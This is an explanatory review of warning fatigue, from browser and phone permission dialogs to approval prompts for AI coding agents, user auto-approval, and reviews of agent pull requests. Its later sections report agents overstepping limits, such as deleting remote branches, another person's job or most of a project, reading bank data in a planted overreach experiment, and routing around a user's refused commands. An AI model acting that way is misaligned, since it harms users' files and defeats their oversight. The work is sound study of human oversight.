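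Software could also tailor alerts to the prescriber, for example by showing specialists fewer alerts about drugs they use every day. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* (2011) cites a warning against turning alerts off for experts, who still make mistakes when they are distracted or forgetful. A kidney specialist doesn't need an alert that a drug can damage the kidneys, but may still need a reminder that the patient is already taking it.

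## Security warnings and permission dialogs on computers and phones

People were dismissing warnings on computers and phones long before AI agents began asking for permission to act. A browser warning or an app's permission request interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, and they can usually return to it with a click or two. Agents' approval prompts put people in the same position, and some designs copy the older dialogs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe proposed systems that let users choose between options such as "Always", "Once" and "Never", in the style of phone permissions.

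There is good evidence that people pay less attention to these dialogs when they see them repeatedly. This is easy to confuse with the false claim that people always ignore warnings.

### Consent out of habit

In a field experiment reported in *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Its 12 versions differed in look and wording, including the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. People consented less often when the request was polite, contrary to what earlier findings in social psychology suggested. They also consented less often when the button text made it clear that the decision was voluntary. They accepted more readily the more the dialog resembled a software license agreement.

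The researchers attribute the result to people having grown used to dialogs that leave them no real choice. Someone who refuses a license agreement usually can't install the program, so people learn to accept anything that looks like one. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the dialog, not how many license agreements each person had seen. Some people may also have refused because they learned from the button text that the decision was voluntary.

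If the explanation is right, a new dialog can fail the first time it appears, because people bring a habit from other dialogs. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites a laboratory study with a similar result: participants remembered how they had responded to earlier security warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the level of risk had changed.

### Permissions that few people noticed or understood

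In 2011, Android phones showed an app's permissions only during installation. After pressing "Download", the user saw a page listing what the app could use, such as the camera or the contact list, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25, watching them install apps on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security, so that participants would behave normally.

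In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people the researchers assessed in person, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but didn't look, and 10 didn't know that the page listed any. The two results are close, but the in-person sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

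Of the ten people who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them, three said they used to look. One woman had worried about apps tracking her location until she found that many of the apps she installed requested permission to do so. About 90% of apps produced a permission warning, so the warning could hardly help anyone identify a malicious app. These users may have become habituated, or they may have reasonably concluded that the page gave them little information.

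Getting people to look at permissions would have solved only part of the problem, because people often misunderstood them. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow an app to do. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions did somewhat better than the rest but still answered only 30% of the questions correctly. The headings on the page may have misled people. The page listed permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought this permission let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it let the app place calls.

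The system did help some people. One in five interviewees could describe a specific time they had canceled an installation because of the permissions. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews, so a careful minority may have protected other users by writing about what they found.

### Most people heeded most browser warnings

The belief that people ignore browser warnings comes largely from laboratory studies. In one from 2009, 90% of participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through a security warning to reach their bank's website. But when other researchers repeated the study with Internet Explorer 7 and a newer version of Firefox, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier study, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, compared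 with 36% of those using their own passwords.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using data from everyday browsing. Between late April and early July 2013, they recorded how users who had agreed to share usage data responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Malware and phishing warnings appeared when a site was on Google's list of sites that infect computers or trick visitors into giving up information. Nearly all of these warnings were correct. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity. An attacker intercepting the connection can cause this, but so can a badly configured server.

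| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. The exception, Chrome's SSL warning, made up about two-thirds of all warnings recorded, so people still clicked through roughly half overall.

The old belief that users ignore security warnings still appears in research on AI agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compare approval prompts with browser security, "where users click through 90%+ of SSL warnings without reading them". That figure is close to the 2009 laboratory result but far above the field rate for either browser.

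Clicking through also doesn't prove that someone ignored a warning, just as overriding a drug alert doesn't prove that a doctor failed to read it. The person may already know, for example, that a site at work has a faulty certificate. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which SSL warnings were false, but many probably were, and people may have taken them less seriously than malware warnings for that reason. Experience with a site may matter too. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that people's browsing history affected whether they heeded Chrome's malware warnings.

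Technical knowledge doesn't seem to make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, while Firefox users on Windows clicked through 8.9%. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, so the Linux users may have trusted their own judgment more.

### Fewer and stronger browser warnings

Older browsers often relied on small icons and toolbar messages that people could overlook, but by 2013 newer ones filled the page with a warning that the user had to deal with. Interrupting people helped in one experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, in which researchers sent participants fake shopping emails that led to phishing sites. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting one and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting one.

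The 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates for SSL warnings suggests that design matters, but the two rates cover different sets of warnings. Chrome did not let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, and the study left those warnings out. Firefox users could click through on most of the same sites but were probably more careful there. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this difference in coverage could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

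Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate and visits a second such site nine times. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, for a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome they see ten and click through nine, for a rate of 90%, although they have made the same choices.

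In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to see either the usual warning or one of six alternatives, to isolate the effect of design. The experiment ran for ten days in August 2013 and recorded 130,754 warnings. A near-copy of Firefox's warning reduced the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation dialog, where about 15% of users turned back. After accounting for this difference, the researchers estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap in click-through rates between the two browsers.

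Most of the individual design features Felt and colleagues tested made little difference. A drawing of a policeman didn't help, and a drawing of a criminal lowered click-through by only 1.4 points. Removing the human figure from the copied Firefox warning had no effect. The copy also required a second click to continue, but 98% of people who made the first click made the second. Firefox's confirmation dialog deterred more people, perhaps because it was more complicated. The researchers suspected that the copy worked better because of its wording, layout or default button.

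Some indirect evidence supports showing fewer warnings. When an ordinary website loaded an item from a dangerous one, such as an infected advertisement, Firefox silently blocked the item and displayed the rest of the page. Chrome showed a full-page malware warning, which people may not have believed if they trusted the site. The share of Chrome's malware warnings that users clicked through ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, while Firefox's rate stayed within one percentage point of its average. Akhawe and Felt thought that these warnings about trusted sites made Chrome's rate less stable. If so, Firefox protected its users better in these cases by blocking the item without asking them.

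### How quickly attention fades

The browser data also contain signs of fatigue. Among people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. People responded fastest to the most common type of error.

| Certificate error | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Clicked through | Time for about half to click through |
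|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt read this as evidence of warning fatigue, but they also suggested that people may have clicked faster because they knew what the problem was. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer produces the same error on every visit, so regular visitors expect it. An expired certificate is more surprising because the site used to work.

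Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% immediately noticed the change. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by two-thirds.

Researchers at Brigham Young University used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to look for habituation in the brain. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and continued to fall after that. But the experiment took place in a single session, so it couldn't show whether attention returned after a break.

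Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (2017), scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days as they viewed images of 40 security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and each of these appeared four times a day. Brain activity and the number of places where people's eyes rested both fell sharply after the first viewing. Both partly recovered overnight, but attention still declined over the week.

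The researchers concluded that habituation is an automatic brain response rather than willful carelessness. Their results show that it happens quickly and that a night's rest doesn't fully reverse it. But people recognize any picture faster once they have seen it, so someone who only glances at a familiar warning may still know exactly what it means. Participants in the scanner also had no website to visit and nothing to lose, so the scans can't show how often they would have clicked through a real warning.

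Real warnings are also much rarer. In the Chrome experiment, the click-through rate for the copied Firefox warning stayed steady over the ten days, including among people who saw it more than once. So an occasional warning may keep its effect for at least ten days.

### Changing a warning's appearance

If people stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same, changing its appearance might help. The Brigham Young researchers call warnings that change in this way "polymorphic". They tested 12 variations and kept the four that held attention best in brain scans: adding a symbol such as an exclamation point, turning the background red, jiggling the warning, and enlarging it as it appeared. In the five-day experiment, people's attention to the changing warnings declined less than their attention to the fixed ones, and this advantage lasted all week.

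Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. People heeded the warnings less and less as the weeks passed. The decline was much slower among those who saw warnings whose appearance changed, and they still heeded them at a high rate at the end.

This is some of the best evidence that habituation affects what people do as well as where they look. Changing a warning's appearance doesn't make it more accurate or less frequent, so if the two groups saw similar warnings equally often, reasoned discounting and overload can't easily explain why one group kept responding better. Part of the benefit might still come from the particular designs rather than the changes between them, since a red or jiggling warning could seem more serious even if it looked the same every time.

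Three weeks is also short compared with the years people spend using a phone. Someone who learns that the red warning and the jiggling warning are both usually false alarms has good reason to dismiss either one. Changing a warning's appearance can restore attention, but it doesn't help the people in the Android study who read the permissions and misunderstood them.

### Asking at the moment of use

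Android later moved requests for its more sensitive permissions from installation to when an app first needs them. A person who taps a microphone button and then sees a request to use the microphone can guess why. A request for the contact list from a flashlight app looks out of place. Users can also refuse a single permission and keep the app, which the old installation page did not allow.

The study of the old system gives some indirect support for this change. Felt and colleagues expected people to understand permissions better in the context of a familiar app, so they asked interviewees to explain the permissions of one they had recently used. About 24% showed a competent understanding, while 3% of survey respondents answered all three quiz questions correctly. But the interviews and the quiz measured understanding differently, and the interviewers gave people several chances to explain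 each permission. The comparison can't show whether people make better decisions when they see a request while using an app.

Asking for permission at the moment of use also interrupts people, and may replace one installation page with several requests. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users who felt overwhelmed by prompts often granted more permissions than they should have. A higher refusal rate wouldn't prove that the prompts protect people either, because people can refuse harmless requests as thoughtlessly as they accept dangerous ones.

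Another proposal, which Felt and colleagues mention, is to build permission into something the user already does. For example, pressing a camera button inside an app could give the app permission to take that one picture, leaving no extra dialog for the user to approve by reflex. This works only when an action makes the user's intention clear, so it can't cover an app that needs the user's location while running in the background.

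### Typing a number to approve a login

Many organizations ask employees to confirm each login on their phones, in the simplest version by tapping "Approve". Attackers who have stolen an employee's password have sent repeated login requests until the employee, tired of the requests, approved one.

To prevent this, designers made the login screen display a number that the employee has to type into the app on their phone. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, and the employee can't approve the request without knowing it.

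Typing the number is a stronger safeguard than an extra click because it requires information that the employee normally has only if they started the login themselves. The protection therefore doesn't depend on how carefully they read the request. In the Chrome experiment, almost everyone who had decided to continue made the second click, because it required no information and hardly any effort. However, the case for typing a number is based on how the system works, and the browser experiments don't measure how many break-ins this step prevents.

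An attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be from technical support and read out the number. A fake login page can also display the number from the real page. In that case the employee meant to log in, so typing the number feels normal.

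## Approval prompts and code review: do AI agents train people to say yes?

A coding agent can run hundreds of commands and file operations in one session, usually with the same computer access as the person who started it. Surveys and usage data show that people approve most of an agent's permission requests and that many people review them less closely over time. It is much harder to find out whether they also approve more of the requests they should refuse.

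### When an agent asks and what the user sees

The model inside an agent requests file edits and commands, and a surrounding program, called a harness, carries them out. The harness also determines which requests need the user's approval first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default rules of six coding agents. Inside the project folder, Anthropic's Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a file, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor do not. Outside the folder, Claude Code and OpenCode ask, Gemini CLI and Copilot refuse, and Cursor goes ahead without asking. Codex asks before reading a file there and refuses to change one.

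These rules cover only the agent's built-in file tools. Agents also run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start almost any program. Most of the six decide whether to run a command, block it or ask the user by checking its text against a list of patterns. OpenCode comes with 10 such rules and Claude Code with about 150. But a command's text is a poor guide to what it will do. A rule against the usual delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python, and a program on the safe list can do damage if the agent runs it with unusual settings. The lists also trigger prompts for many harmless commands.

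Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in deployed products show the raw command on a single line. File edits more often come with a preview of the change, which is easier to judge. In one case that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file to confirm the result. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". That command edits files in place, so choosing this option would also approve later edits to other files.

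A short command can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code is in the file "setup.py". Even someone who reads the prompt carefully won't know what they are approving.

### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that repeatedly clicking to approve leads to approval fatigue. The post introduces a feature that hands most approvals to an automated reviewer, so Anthropic had a reason to present the prompts as ineffective. The post includes no estimate of how many accepted requests users should have refused.

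Agents probably propose few actions that a person should reject. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public developer interface appeared to be irreversible. This is only a rough guide, because a user may want an irreversible action, and a reversible one may still be a mistake.

Suppose users should refuse 1% of requests for safety reasons. A user who approves 93% refuses 7%, so at least six of every seven refusals are of harmless requests. That is plausible, since people also refuse requests because they want the agent to work differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%) or had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach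 (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

Two users can both approve 93% of requests and prevent very different amounts of harm, like the two hospitals with the same override rate. Suppose each user receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The careful user refuses most of the harmful requests and some harmless ones for practical reasons. The reflexive user refuses 7% of all requests at random.

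| | Careful user | Reflexive user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 93% | 93% |
| Harmless requests refused | 610 | 693 |
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 7 |
| Harmful requests approved | 10 | 93 |

Watching the approval rate over time wouldn't help much either. If a third user refuses 90 of the 100 harmful requests and nothing else, the approval rate is 99.1%. If the same user later refuses only 10 of them, it is 99.9%. The rate has risen by only 0.8 percentage points, while the number of harmful requests approved has risen from 10 to 90.

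As with drug alerts, the useful measure is the share of bad requests that people stop. To find out whether prompts train people to say yes, researchers would have to track that share as the same people see more prompts. But someone has to decide which requests were bad, and the command alone often doesn't show this, because an ordinary command such as deleting a branch can be wrong given what the user asked for. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

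Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting the bad requests themselves, as in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where a simulated agent went beyond the user's instructions. The 93% figure did not come from such a test, and it leaves out everyone who has turned the prompts off.

### Users who turn the prompts off

Full auto-approval lets Claude Code run a whole session without asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's data on accounts opened after September 19, 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

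Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so this may not be the decline in vigilance it looks like. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. That is nearly double, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as slight.

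Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is reasonable, because someone who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. Some of the users' trust in the agent may also be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

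But oversight could be falling even as interruptions rise. A user who sees no prompts can object only by interrupting, so some interruptions replace refusals. For example, if each turn contains five requests and a user has a 7% chance of refusing each one, about 30% of turns will include a refusal. If this user switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, the interruption rate may have gone up, but the share of turns in which they object has fallen by more than two-thirds.

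The reasons for interrupting don't point clearly to safety either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common categories is about stopping a dangerous action. (Claude sorted the reasons, since privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.)

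Interrupting also works only if the user is watching at the right moment. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A user who checks every few minutes can stop an agent from spending an hour on the wrong approach, but will usually be too late to stop it from deleting a folder or sending a password to the wrong place.

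Some of the difference between new and experienced users may have nothing to do with attention. Claude Code asks about each action by default, so people who wanted more automation all along may take a while to change the setting. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And the people with 750 sessions are unusual, since reaching that number between September 19 and the report's publication on February 18 took about five sessions a day. They may have favored auto-approval from the beginning.

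Anthropic advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, because these would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent and would benefit if there were no such rules, though it could still be right. Its data show how people supervise the agent, but not how much harm they miss with or without such rules.

### What developers say about their own attention

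For *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom went on to the questions about permissions.

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
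| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The answers overlap, so the 20.6% who approve by default may include people who also skim or even read carefully. Someone might approve file edits by default but study every deletion. Most said they check some kinds of requests more carefully, including requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and unexpected requests (63.6%).

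These people seem to sort requests by apparent risk, much as the nurses in Philadelphia did with alarms. This saves effort and may work well when the danger is visible, but it fails when a harmful action looks familiar, such as running "python3 setup.py".

All three explanations that researchers have offered for alarm fatigue appear in the interviews. One participant worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and said, "after that, I stopped caring". This could be habituation or a reasonable judgment that the next request would be harmless too. The same person said there were too many requests to go through, which is overload. Another participant approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

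One participant had a more unusual reason to doubt that prompts were worthwhile. After the participant refused several requests while debugging with Codex, the agent stopped asking and took another route, and the participant couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to one command, but if the user objected to the whole idea, the refusal accomplishes nothing. People who experience this a few times have another reason not to read the next request.

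Salerno and colleagues had no logs to compare with the answers. They suspect that more than 33.6% have become less careful, because people may not notice or admit it. The answers also depended on how a question was worded. When asked about permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention, although only 47.7% had said they read requests carefully. The participants were volunteers, many from the researchers' contacts and from online communities, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

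Wu and colleagues asked more specifically how often developers approve each of seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Across the seven types, 64% gave one of those answers for at least one. The 64% sounds worse than it is because it counts any developer who often approves web searches without close review, even one who checks everything else. The 21% is more worrying because nobody can undo a password leak.

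Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether any of these people used to be more careful.

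### Damage after auto-approval or an unclear prompt

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to demonstrated harm. For each report, they looked for contributing causes in the model, the harness and the user's review of the agent's actions.

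Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had switched on auto-approval, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the user got an approval prompt without enough information for a sound decision. Six reports must have involved both. The researchers argue that people turn to auto-approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

The 31 reports illustrate that approval prompts can fail for reasons other than fatigue. Even a user who reads every word can't tell that a script is harmful if the prompt shows only its name. Similarly, Android users read permission requests but misunderstood them. Fewer prompts would give people more time for each one, but people would still need to know what the command would do.

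Some users turn off a protection for a good reason and then forget about it or leave it off. One person turned off Cursor's protection against deletion so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the harm could be undone, 40% described a permanent loss, so noticing the mistake afterwards was too late.

The reports don't show that auto-approval makes harm more likely. It played a part in 28% of them, but Claude Code users run 20% to over 40% of their sessions with auto-approval, depending on their experience. On those figures, auto-approval is no more common in the reports than in ordinary use. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 different agents and some people probably didn't mention their settings. A proper estimate would need the number of sessions that went well, and people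 rarely report those publicly.

### Reviewers who see many pull requests

Developers get another chance to say no after the agent finishes. On GitHub and similar sites, an agent submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. The reviewer can read the whole change at their own pace instead of answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

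Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not be careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code did report more care with some of the riskiest actions, such as destructive commands. Evidence about code review therefore can't replace evidence about prompts, but code review is much better recorded, because GitHub keeps each reviewer's decisions in order.

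*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, in public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark). A reviewer could approve the change, request changes or just comment. The approval rate is the share of all reviews that were approvals, so if the rate is 30%, the other 70% includes comments as well as requests for changes.

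The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, though not steadily, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comparing the early and late halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller increase in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because the halves also include the reviews in the middle. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same.

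Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments, which are remarks attached to particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most tended to cut back their comments the most. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of reflexive approval, because they think reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely as before.

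Comments mostly measure how many problems a reviewer raises, although that argument treats them as a measure of inspection. Someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to say about it. The average number of comments would therefore fall as approvals rose, even if reviewers were just as attentive. For example, if approving reviews contained 0.3 comments on average and all others 1.3, an increase in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews would cut the overall average from 1.02 to 0.88, which is more than half of the decline the researchers found.

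The timing data are also ambiguous. The median wait between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had a growing backlog and spent less time reading. The longer wait fits a backlog, but the records don't show how long reviewers spent reading.

#### Ruling out other explanations

The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including whether agents' pull requests had become smaller and therefore easier to approve. The median size hardly changed, but size is only a crude measure of difficulty and a poor guide to whether the code works.

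They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. If all reviewers had become more lenient between January and July, for instance because the agents improved, the date should predict approval better than the number of reviews someone had done. They fitted a statistical model with both factors for each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. This favors experience, but the two effects are hard to tell apart because each person's review count and the date always increase together. Half of the 400 reviewers also had 17 or fewer reviews, which is little data for estimating two effects.

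If habituation to agents in general caused the increase, it should appear whichever agent a person reviews.

| Agent | Reviewers with at least five reviews | Change in approval rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

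Only the increase for Copilot is clearly above zero. The estimates for the other agents are too imprecise to show whether their reviewers changed less or were too few for a change to be detected. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the increases for Copilot, Codex and Devin were much closer together, at about 9 to 10 points each. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the reviewers changed. But the result rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and almost none of these people had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison.

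#### The comparison with human-written code

The most informative check compares agents' pull requests with 6,618 that people wrote for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and human code in 37.8%. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 percentage points above that. The gap was wider in July, but that month's figure for human code comes from only 207 reviews.

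Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. Either they had changed how they treated agents' code, or the code itself had changed. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because better agents would produce the same pattern as complacent reviewers. It also uses monthly totals rather than tracking individual reviewers, because only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods.

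One possible reason approvals of human code fell is that developers began giving routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones for themselves. Agents' pull requests would then become easier to approve on average and human ones harder, even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. The size of agents' pull requests remained stable, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but routine changes aren't always short.

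Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. All four agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. If 28% of the early changes and 42% of the later ones were ready for approval, perfectly attentive reviewers would have produced the same increase in approvals. If quality stayed the same, the reviewers were letting more faulty code through. Neither the approval rates nor the comments show which explanation is correct.

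Developers often undo or fix a faulty change within weeks, so researchers could use later records to check whether changes approved late in the period caused more problems than those approved early. They would have to compare changes of similar difficulty and track both groups for the same length of time. A higher fault rate among the later changes would be strong evidence that scrutiny had declined, while a steady or lower rate would suggest that the reviewers' trust was mostly justified.

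Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Rotation makes sense if repetition wears down attention. But if experienced reviewers approve more because they have learned what an agent does well, rotation would replace them with people who know less about its weaknesses. Yu and colleagues also recommend showing reviewers their own approval rate over time next to the number of defects later found in the code, which would be useful in either case.

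## Experiments on what people approve when an agent asks

In two experiments from 2026, researchers planted bad requests among the actions of simulated agents. One experiment compared ways of dividing decisions between the person and the system, and the other changed what the prompt showed.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. These tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

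One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer (a model that decides for the user whether an action may run) allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt. All three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions, including any amount or recipient.

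| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including rule setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

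### Why the rules let more overreach through

Few of the rules allowed or forbade actions outright. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half of the participants (16 of 35) chose "ask" for all four categories.

The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group, seven for each person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 (66.8%). The group that decided on every action approved 40.3% of its overreach prompts.

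These approvals account for the whole difference in protection. If the rules group had approved each type of overreach as often as the first group did, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the first group's 59.6%.

It is harder to say why the rules group approved so much more. Part of the difference may come from who saw each prompt. Someone strongly opposed to the assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and skip that prompt, which left more permissive people to answer it. But even if participants had refused all 46 actions that their rules settled in advance, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

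Choosing "ask" may also have felt like taking a precaution, which made the later prompt seem a formality, though the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so those who let the most overreach through apparently didn't realize they were less protected.

Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" for private information. A "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful there, because both actions in that category were overreach. But people couldn't know what the assistant would request, and a ban on a whole category can easily block something useful. "Never" rules blocked 11 required actions in other categories.

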